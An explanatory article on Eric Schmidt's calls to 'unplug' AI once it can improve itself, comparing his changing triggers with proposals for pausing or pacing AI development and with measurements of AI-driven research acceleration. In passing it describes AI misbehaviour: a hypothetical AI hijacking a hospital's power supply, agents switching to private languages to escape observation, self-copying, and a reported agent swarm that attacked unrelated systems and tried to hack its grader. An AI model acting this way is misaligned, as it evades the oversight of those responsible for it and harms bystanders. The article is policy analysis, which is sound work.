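# Eric Schmidt's call to "unplug" AI once it can improve itself

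## What Schmidt said, from 2024 to 2026

Eric Schmidt is an American technology investor who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. On 15 December 2024 he said on ABC's *This Week* that people should seriously think about unplugging an AI system once it can improve itself. By unplugging he meant stopping the system by whatever means work, and he has more than once called the word a metaphor. He has raised the idea both before and since that broadcast, and almost every time he has given a different condition for unplugging.

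Schmidt has a lot of money in the industry he talks of interrupting. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that he owns about 1% of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He bought in during 2021, at a valuation of $461 million. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put its value the next day at around $1.1 trillion. If the 1% figure is right and he has kept the shares, they would be worth roughly $11 billion at that valuation. He also co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which is planning data-centre campuses in West Texas (Texas Pacific Land, *Bolt and TPL Announce Strategic Agreement to Pursue Data Center Development*). Fortune (2026) reported that Bolt had raised $150 million in initial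 capital. His defence interest is in drones. In July 2025, as chief executive of the manufacturer Swift Beat, he signed a supply agreement with Ukraine, which the country's presidential office announced in *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025).

A real shutdown would cost Schmidt a fortune, so his call to unplug AI would conflict with his financial interests once AI reaches the threshold he describes, which he has nearly always placed a few years ahead. His other standing position, that the United States must build faster than China, benefits his investments today, though these interests don't make him wrong about either.

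### Agents and recursive self-improvement

His argument relies on two technical terms. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as writing and running software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies. Schmidt's example, in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, is an agent that reads all of chemistry, forms some hypotheses, tests them in a laboratory and adds the results to its knowledge.

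Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the next AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it more strictly, as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human involved, and Anthropic says nobody has reached that point. Schmidt usually means something looser. In a conversation at the TED conference in April 2025, he described it as the computer being "off learning, and you don't know what it's learning", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*.

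Schmidt worries about people losing sight of what a system is doing, while Anthropic's definition concerns who does the work of building a successor. An agent that spent a month teaching itself chemistry with nobody watching would fit Schmidt's description, even though it built no successor. A system that designed its successor while engineers checked every step would fit Anthropic's definition, but arguably not Schmidt's.

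### The ABC interview

Schmidt was on *This Week* to talk about *Genesis*, a book on AI that he wrote with Craig Mundie and the late Henry Kissinger. The host, George Stephanopoulos, picked out a sentence saying that machines able to find their own objectives were not far away. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24* (2024), Schmidt replied that agents would come first, then agents with more powerful goals, and that eventually somebody would tell the computer to "learn everything and do everything". He called that a dangerous point and said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it."

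"Seriously think about" is much weaker than "unplug it", which is how the remark tends to circulate. Schmidt also changed the trigger partway through his answer. He first described the danger as an instruction that a person chooses to type, then as an ability, which a system could have even if no one gave the instruction. He did not say whether a machine should stay on if it could improve itself but the company that owned it chose not to set it going.

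Stephanopoulos then asked whether such a system might be able to counter efforts to unplug it. Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug metaphorically", and moved straight on to the benefits, saying that everyone would have a polymath in their pocket and Stephanopoulos would have Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci advising him on his show. This did not answer the question, because having someone ready to pull the plug is useful only if the system can't stop them.

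The headlines underplayed the rest of the interview. Schmidt said that AI companies put a great deal of effort into testing their models, but that competition was so fierce that one might skip the tests and release something harmful. Asked how anyone would know, he said people would find out afterwards. He had thought China was a couple of years behind, but now believed it had caught up in six months. He then predicted that AI systems would begin to do their own research, perhaps in the next year or two, and that rivals would struggle to catch whoever got there first. He said it was "crucial that America wins this race".

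Within a few minutes, Schmidt presented AI that does its own research both as the reason to consider unplugging AI and as the goal. He did not seem to notice the conflict, and Stephanopoulos did not raise it.

At the end of the interview, Stephanopoulos asked Schmidt what three orders he would give to bring AI under control if he were emperor of the world for an hour. ABC News reported two. The most important was to make sure the West wins, with more money, hardware and people. The other was to work out the worst possible cases and build a second AI system to watch the first, because he did not think humans would be able to police AI themselves. Neither was to unplug AI. He also said, citing Kissinger, that technologists like him should not make these decisions alone, and that governments were not yet doing what was needed but would have to.

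### Agents that people cannot follow

Seven months earlier, in the May 2024 interview with Noema, Schmidt raised the idea of unplugging in response to agents developing their own language, not self-improvement. He told the interviewer, Nathan Gardels, that three developments were about to combine: models that could take in unlimited text, agents that could learn, and software that wrote itself on request. Millions of agents would then start working together on problems. Some people, he said, expected the agents to develop a language of their own, at which point humans would no longer understand what the models were doing. He asked, "Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" and said that, in his view, this was "the limit".

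Later in the interview, Schmidt described informal talks with Chinese counterparts. He said his side was not ready to discuss the long-term threat of recursive self-improvement with anyone, because they did not yet understand it.

He also told Gardels that capabilities would build up month by month, with no single day on which people realised what had happened. He is probably right, and that is a problem for any plan that depends on somebody acting at the right moment. His practical suggestions in 2024 did not depend on such a moment. He expected AI to do most of the checking of other AI, and he wanted the United States and China to warn each other before training anything completely new at the frontier. He also suspected that both countries would end up keeping a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns, which would mean guarding the dangerous machines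 rather than switching them off.

His bluntest version comes from a Harvard talk called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead". Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribed part of it in an undated post. In the talk, Schmidt combines the two triggers. He predicts that some years after AI reaches a general, human-like level, the computers will begin talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence will climb very fast. His response was "We're going to unplug them all", without the qualifier "think about".

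He then told a story to explain the danger. An evil person orders a computer to learn everything, try really hard and start immediately. The computer learns French, then science, people and politics. In time it learns about electricity, including that it needs electricity itself. To get more, it hacks into a hospital and takes the hospital's supply.

In the story, the machine steals power without being asked to, because power helps with its task, and almost any open-ended task would give it the same reason. This is the strongest argument for caution Schmidt has offered, but it also weakens the case for relying on unplugging, since the machine's first hostile act is to secure electricity from a source its owner does not control. He told the Harvard audience that most people in the industry who had thought about it expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement began, which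 made sense to him.

### The list of triggers

At TED in April 2025, the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, asked Schmidt about the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had urged AI companies that week to stop developing autonomous agents. Schmidt thought stopping was unworkable in a competitive world market. He asked the audience to imagine that they were all agents working in English until one of them decided that a private computer language would be more efficient. "The correct answer is unplug you," he said, according to Coconote's transcript. The agent might be doing something terrible or something wonderful, and people watching could not tell which. Schmidt considered the ability to observe the system a core requirement.

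He went on to say that the industry had a set of criteria for when to unplug, again metaphorically, and he gave examples:

- recursive self-improvement "which you can't control"
- direct access to weapons
- systems copying themselves elsewhere without permission

He named no company or document, so it is hard to know whose criteria these were or whether anyone had promised to act on them. He also worded the first criterion differently than he had on ABC, where the ability to self-improve was enough. At TED the improvement had to be out of control, so the criterion depends heavily on who judges that, presumably the company running the system.

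That same month he gave a talk at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him as saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and no longer "have to listen to us". Taken literally, this meant that AI had already crossed the threshold, and by the rule he had given ABC four months earlier, people should already have been discussing whether to unplug it. He did not draw that conclusion, and City AM also quotes him as saying that scientists are in charge and AI is helping them. He seems to have meant automated science, in which AI proposes hypotheses, robotic laboratories test them and the results feed back in, rather than anything close to a system that builds its own successor.

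He had dropped the claim by 1 December 2025, when he spoke at a Harvard Kennedy School forum. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, he said that computers learning on their own was "not true today" and that people still had to tell them to learn. Someone would eventually have to say that things had gone too far, he said, but "it is not agreed to where that point is."

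This is hard to reconcile with the industry criteria he had described in April. Developers may agree on the kinds of event that should worry them but not on how much of each is too much. Self-improvement, unlike self-copying, comes in degrees. Even so, nobody can use a list without thresholds to decide when to act. At the same forum he called for more American funding of open-source AI, to compete with China's. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

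### His forecasts

Schmidt coined the term "San Francisco consensus", which The Harvard Crimson traces to April 2025, for a belief he finds among nearly everyone he knows in the city's AI industry. They expect agents to spread and AI to start doing AI research. Schmidt pictures a million artificial researchers in place of a thousand human ones. They then expect progress to accelerate and superintelligence to follow within a few years. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Fortune (2025), Schmidt defined superintelligence as intelligence "beyond the sum of all humans".

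He reports this consensus more than he endorses it. According to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, the organiser's summary of a keynote he gave, the consensus is that the world will be transformed in about three years, while Schmidt expects it to take about six.

| When he spoke | What he predicted | Time allowed | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Noema | Agents that work together, perhaps in their own language | Within five years, not ten | 2029 |
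| December 2024, ABC News | AI systems that do their own research | Maybe a year or two | End of 2026 |
| April 2025, think-tank talk, City AM | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers | One year | April 2026 |
| April 2025, TED, Coconote | A dangerous standoff between states nearing superintelligence | Probably five years | 2030 |
| July 2025, Fortune | Specialised AI "savants" in every field | Within five years | 2030 |
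| Undated keynote, RAISE Summit | AI transforms the world | About six years (consensus: about three) | – |
| December 2025, The Harvard Crimson | AI that learns on its own | Four years | 2029 |

Each row forecasts a different event, so the dates are not revisions of one forecast. The two most similar forecasts, agents beyond human understanding and AI that learns on its own, are both for 2029, although Schmidt made them nineteen months apart. His date for the kind of AI he would unplug has stayed fairly steady.

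The deadline for Schmidt's forecast about programmers was April 2026. In March, he described programmers who had become directors of a programming system, and he expected the very best of them to become more valuable. That is a large change to the job, but it isn't what he had predicted.

### March 2026 and after

Schmidt recently discussed the subject most fully at the Abundance Summit, in a session with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He called recursive self-improvement interesting and terrifying, and said "It's not happening yet." He now said the San Francisco consensus was that superintelligence was two to three years away.

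He had spent the previous week reviewing work on the problem. He said that scientists did not agree on an approach, and that laboratory tests had shown self-improvement only in limited cases that were more like demonstrations. His test for real self-improvement was whether a machine could follow this instruction: "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned." He said that query doesn't work yet. It is nearly the same as the command in the hospital story and the ABC interview. Unlike his usual descriptions of the threshold, this test was something a person could try, but a machine that passed it would already be carrying out the instruction he had called dangerous.

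He was also less hopeful about stopping AI development, which he said in passing was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". He thought it might take a disaster, ideally a small one, such as a biological attack made possible by AI, to bring American and Chinese leaders to the table, and he stressed that he was describing this, not recommending it. He wanted America to do whatever it took to win the race. Near the end, according to The Singju Post, he said, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down." He wanted to shape the technology and keep it from crossing certain lines. He named one, harm to children, having spoken earlier about teenagers and suicide. He said there were others but did not list self-improvement among them.

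Later in 2026 he recorded an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund. Two press accounts of it from late October don't mention unplugging. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, reports his guess that a company of 10,000 people has a couple of thousand it doesn't need. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), adds that he still saw a barrier to fundamental discovery, since a model trained on all the mathematics available in 1902 could not have arrived at general relativity. It also attributes to experts a forecast that human-level general AI is five to ten years away.

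"Unplug it" returned to the news that autumn. On 21 September the Bosnian site Dnevnik.ba ran the phrase as the headline of *Bivši šef Google* (2026), crediting the Times of India and linking it to that month's resignations and warnings at AI companies. The substance matches the 2024 Noema interview point for point, including the thousand-step recipes and the agent that studies chemistry, so this was almost certainly an old remark being recirculated. The 2026 version is more forceful, because Schmidt tells people to pull the plug, whereas in Noema's edited text he asks whether to do so.

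## Stop earlier, slow down together or keep going

Axios and Fortune reported Schmidt's ABC remark within a day, and the headlines were fairly careful with it. Axios' *Ex-Google CEO warns there's a time to consider "unplugging" AI systems* (2024) and The Hill's *Former Google CEO* kept the idea of considering, and Fortune's headline quoted "seriously think about" in full. The text of the Fortune and Futurism stories was stronger. In Fortune's *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, Confino (2024) paraphrased Schmidt as saying that AI might need a kill switch. Confino added that humans must make sure an AI can't resist being shut down, but Stephanopoulos had raised that as a question and Schmidt had not answered it. Futurism opened by saying that humans might have to unplug AI "before it's too late", which replaced Schmidt's condition, that AI can improve itself,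 with a deadline.

The Hill also reported that Schmidt wanted the United States to be the first to develop AI that does its own research. Fortune and Futurism reported his worry about self-improving AI but left this out.

None of these three stories quoted an expert replying to Schmidt. Confino cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but only as background. Hinton's dated from 2023 and Musk's from that October. Futurism's writer came closest to a rebuttal, calling the idea that AI should police AI "a pretty strange take". The serious alternatives to Schmidt's proposal came later, mostly from people who were not responding to him.

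### Stopping before the threshold

According to Coconote's transcript, Bilawal Sidhu raised Yoshua Bengio's call for a halt to autonomous agents with Schmidt at TED. That halt would have stopped the industry well before the point at which Schmidt would unplug AI.

There is a good argument for drawing the line at agents. Nearly everything on Schmidt's list of triggers requires one. A system that only answers questions can't copy itself to another computer, break into a hospital's power supply or spend a month learning unobserved. People would also decide while still fully in control, whereas under Schmidt's plan they would have to switch off a machine that may have reasons to stop them. And a company knows whether it is building agents, even if the boundary between an agent and a chatbot with a few tools is blurry.

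The drawback is that, as Sidhu pointed out, the companies planned to build agents as their next product. Many of the benefits Schmidt hopes for, such as automated chemistry, also depend on agents.

Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate" and disputed only the remedy. He objected that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work" and said the industry should find guardrails instead. But his own proposal to unplug AI also requires stopping in that market. If competition would make Bengio's plan fail, it should make Schmidt's fail too, and probably more easily, because Schmidt would have a company stop when it has the most to lose.

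He explained why a few minutes later, asking Sidhu to imagine being six months ahead of a rival on the way to superintelligence. Schmidt argued that even with a gap this small, the outcome depends entirely on the slope of improvement. In his scenario, the leader's artificial programmers need only electricity and don't quit, so its progress speeds up, and speeds up again near superintelligence, until the rival has to admit, "I will not be able to catch you."

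As a made-up example, if capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half the leader's capability. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, a rival still six months behind has only one sixty-fourth, even though neither has slowed down.

Schmidt used the argument to explain why a desperate rival might turn to sabotage. The same argument also gives the leader a very strong reason never to unplug, but he did not draw that conclusion.

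The evidence so far doesn't suggest that a lead in AI would be impossible to close. Schmidt had told ABC that China closed a gap of a couple of years in six months, and at TED he said American companies had benefited immediately from methods published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ideas leak and rivals copy them, which could change once most of the research happens inside one company's computers, but that is a forecast about conditions nobody has yet seen.

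### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that institutions and alignment research (work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could keep up. This would be a coordinated version of what Schmidt had said wouldn't work. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

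Anthropic acknowledged that a joint pause would be hard to achieve. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. Each would need to check on the others, although a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and any company that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but conceded that such arrangements took decades to build. One company could pause alone immediately, but this would mostly change who was ahead. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Schmidt has suggested several triggers but has said hardly anything about what would end a pause or who would adjudicate.

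*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and gave a slowdown "zero chance". He said Musk, for example, would never slow down. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more urgent appeal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked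 computers.

In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying them for signs of danger to doing human psychology on bacteria. He now favoured slowing down because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. The need to study such models is also the best reply to Bengio's proposal, because a ban on agents would leave researchers with fewer of the systems they most need to understand.

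Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that someone independent can check their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

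Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

Even Musk, who was expected never to slow down, posted "Dario is right", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian's report. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed the essay. Endorsing an essay is easy, so this only slightly weakens Giansiracusa's prediction. The investor Michael Burry called the united front self-serving and said that warnings of danger work as hype before share sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. That question matters even if Amodei is sincere, because slowing everyone down benefits whoever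 is ahead.

Two days after the appeal, Noema's editor, Nathan Gardels, discussed it alongside Schmidt's older idea. In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Gardels (2026) asked whether to "pace the frontier" or pull the plug. He compared the choice with the one doctors face over a brain-dead patient, except that in this case the machine's reasoning is coming alive. He welcomed a prudent pause but questioned whether anyone could develop and enforce safeguards good enough to keep AI under human control. For an insider's view, he turned to Schmidt's 2024 interview.

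Gardels quoted Schmidt as saying, "Pull the plug. Literally, unplug the computer." Dnevnik.ba ran the same forceful version a week later. Gardels linked to a video clip, so this is probably what Schmidt said aloud before Noema edited the text. Gardels was less careful with Amodei. He wrote that Amodei had acknowledged that humans are losing control of the latest models, but Amodei had written that self-improvement could escape human control if companies left it unchecked.

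In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Schmidt would let a system reach the threshold and then consider unplugging it, while Amodei would keep the process slow enough for people to stay in charge of it. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the pause option that Anthropic had called good for the world in June. Perhaps he meant an indefinite stop. He did say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

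Anthropic backed the essay with two measures. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

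### Keeping going

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the opposite answer in the week of Amodei's first essay. On 15 September, he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference: "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). In his view, companies should move as fast as they can.

He had explained his reasons more fully the day before, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the session, reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering ideas. In his account, models learn from context, build up skills, reflect on their mistakes and produce data for further training, and engineers periodically retrain the base model on what it has gathered. He argued that a company can do all this internally, but that it has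 to evaluate and test a product and check that nothing has got worse before releasing it. He thought people were using the term as a weapon, to suggest a process spiralling out of control.

Huang also criticized the forecasters' record. He said that radiologists had not disappeared within five years, as some had predicted, and that the world needed more of them than ever. Nor had half of entry-level jobs vanished within months. He saw the extinction forecasts as another case of educated people attaching numbers to something that no science supported. He is right that no track record supports a confident probability of extinction, but the same objection applies to the forecast he gave within a week. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that he told CBS News the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%.

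China was another of Huang's reasons, as it is for Schmidt. The Korean report *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화* (황, 2026) says Huang described China as catching up quickly with the help of a vast engineering workforce and manufacturing base. He did not think leadership had to come at the expense of safety. The Straits Times (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, reports that he said at the summit that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

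The weak point in Huang's case is its reliance on testing before release. Such testing protects customers from a faulty product, but OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them, so a check at the point of release would have come too late. Huang did allow for trouble inside a company. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, quotes him saying that developers ought to stop for a while or slow down "if they feel that their company is out of control". That is close to the first trigger Schmidt listed at TED, self-improvement that nobody can control, but it leaves the company to judge itself.

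Huang's incentives are at least as obvious as Amodei's. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and the company's shares fell 3.4% on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

### A two-developer game

Schmidt's objection that competition makes stopping unworkable is true only under some conditions. A small game can illustrate which ones, though its numbers are invented.

Two equally matched developers each choose to continue or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If either continues, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. If there is no disaster, a developer that continued alone wins a prize worth W, and if both continued, they split it. A developer that continues alone therefore expects 0.9W − 10. If both continue, each expects 0.45W − 10. A developer that stops while the other continues expects −10, since it shares the risk of disaster and has no chance of the prize.

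| What happens | Your expected result, W = 10 | Your expected result, W = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| You continue, the other stops | −1 | 8 |
| Both continue | −5.5 | −1 |
| You stop, the other continues | −10 | −10 |

With W at 10, a developer does better to stop if the other stops (0 rather than −1) and to continue if the other continues (−5.5 rather than −10). Both would prefer that both stop, but each needs to trust the other to do so. With W at 20, continuing is better whatever the other does, so both continue and get −1 each, although both would get 0 if they stopped. This happens once W is above about 11.1, the point where continuing alone breaks even.

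The kind of agreement needed depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is 10, a developer should stop if it is at least 82% sure that the other will, so the agreement only has to give both developers that confidence. Inspectors inside both companies could provide it, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would be enough.

When the prize is 20, a developer that knows for certain its rival has stopped still gains 8 by cheating, so the agreement also needs a penalty. Suppose the only penalty is that the honest developer starts up again as soon as it discovers the cheating, having lost no ground. A cheat that is caught then ends up with −1 instead of 8, and inspectors would have to catch cheats about 89% of the time to make cheating a bad bet. If the honest developer has lost ground it can't recover, they would have to catch cheats even more often. This is why Schmidt's six-month lead matters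 so much, and why Anthropic worries about training runs that companies can hide. A heavy fine or a criminal law could deter cheating instead, but only where a government can enforce it against everyone in the race.

The size of the prize also depends on timing. If Schmidt is right about the slope, W is modest while superintelligence is years away and rises steeply as it approaches. Two developers might keep an agreement early on but break it when superintelligence is close. His argument is therefore a reason to settle the terms early, as Anthropic proposed, rather than wait for the threshold.

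Who is ahead also matters. If the leader is sure to take the whole prize when both continue, then with W at 10 it would have to be 90% sure of the other's good faith before stopping, up from 82%. The follower gets −10 whether it races or not, so it has good reason to want a deal. Schmidt has spent years urging the United States to be the leader, the position in which an agreement looks least attractive.

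Huang would reject the 10% chance of disaster. At 1%, the switch comes at a W of about 1, and at his 0%, any prize justifies continuing. Someone who shares Bengio's fears would more likely reject the figure of 100 for the loss from a disaster. Raising it to 1,000 moves the switch up to about 111, so stopping together is stable for much larger prizes. Most of the disagreement between the two camps is over these two inputs, which the game can't determine.

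Amodei would object to having only two options. He wants companies to continue more slowly to reduce the 10%, and he would not score a world without advanced AI at 0, because people would go on dying of diseases that it might have cured. Altman told Dreamforce that it was dangerous to talk of slowing down only if rivals do, and he treated safety as each company's own duty, according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. The game cannot represent his view, because it assumes that one developer racing is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer brings a 5% risk and two bring 10%, then with W at 10 a developer whose rival continues scores −5 by stopping and −5.5 by continuing. But a developer whose rival stops would now do better to continue, so each would wait for the other to stop first.

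Anthropic's six-week delay is a small, real example of a company slowing down alone. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think it had lost the race by waiting. But it chose to wait 14 days, while it wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90. That is roughly what a worried company would do in the game when it can't count on its rivals.

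The game also leaves out everyone else. Once W passes about 22, both developers would rather race than stop together, so no agreement between them would last. The rest of the world would still bear the 10% risk, with no say in the decision and, in this version, no share of the prize. Only governments could then make the companies stop.

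## When does an AI system count as improving itself?

AI already writes much of the software that companies use to build the next AI. If that counts as self-improvement, AI has already passed the threshold and the discussion Schmidt asked for is overdue. The test he gave in March 2026 was much harder to meet. It required a machine that learns everything on command and reports what it found. Two other tests fall between these. One is whether an agent can complete research tasks that a person gives it, and the other is whether it can run a whole research project, from choosing the question to deciding what the results mean.

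A story Schmidt told at the Abundance Summit shows that his test requires more than working unsupervised. According to The Singju Post, a programmer at a startup he is involved with writes a specification and a test for judging the result, then starts his agent at seven in the evening and goes to bed. The agent finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt said the same work would once have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google. The agent works alone for nine hours, but a person chose the goal and decided what would count as success. Schmidt's learn-everything machine would have to do both itself.

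Learning alone isn't worrying. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Schmidt said "essentially self-learns", got better at board games by playing against itself. It was trained only to win, as defined by the rules of each game.

As of late 2026, AI meets the first condition, writing code for its successors. It meets the second, completing research tasks, about half the time on tasks of a few hours. OpenAI and Google say people are still involved in their research, so AI doesn't yet run whole projects there. No one has reported an AI system that meets Schmidt's test. The published measurements wouldn't detect one, because they begin with a person assigning a task.

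### What the companies measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

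The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although Google was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

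Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That interview came out on 29 November, weeks after the safety report.

These statements can all be true, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks that people gave to agents, and people presumably avoid giving agents work they expect them to do badly. Google's 88% covers code changes, and a change counts towards it even if a person only directed the work, so an agent could do nearly all the typing on a project without changing the figure.

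Speeding up some tasks also doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and analysing data and six spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If agents do the first part five times as fast, the project still takes 6.8 weeks, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if they did that part instantly, the project would take six weeks.

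Kavukcuoglu also used the term loosely. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he meant AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he did not claim that the loop runs on its own. AI could be a major factor in that kind of progress without speeding it up, if the easy gains are gone and researchers now need the help to keep their old pace. He was also partly explaining a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 variants in about five weeks, but they were versions with different balances of speed and depth, not four successive leaps in ability.

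The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

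That estimate depends heavily on the method used. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models in the benchmark analysis, and other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up its competitors, which is plausible, but the redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system should be unplugged.

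### From a thousand researchers to a million

In Schmidt's account of the San Francisco consensus, going from a thousand human researchers to a million artificial ones helps because AI research has clear metrics, so an agent can tell whether its change improved the model.

A thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times as fast, because many would try the same ideas and all would have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. A simple way to account for this is to assume that, with computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below 1.

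At a power of 0.4, a thousandfold rise gives 1,000^0.4, or about 16 times the pace, so a year of progress would take a little over three weeks. At a power of 0.1, the same rise gives only about twice the pace. Both powers are assumptions, and Schmidt's story depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

METR's estimate offers a check. If the pace at Anthropic has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. At a power of 0.4, a company would need 3.6 times as many researchers to get the same speedup. At 0.1, it would need about 165 times as many. It's hard to believe that agents which fail at most half-day tasks already help as much as that many researchers would, so either 0.1 is too low or METR's estimate is too high. The check is crude because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout,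 although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

A million agents would also cost more than Schmidt implied when he said you just feed them electricity. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so a company that switched on a million agents might have little computing power left to test their ideas.

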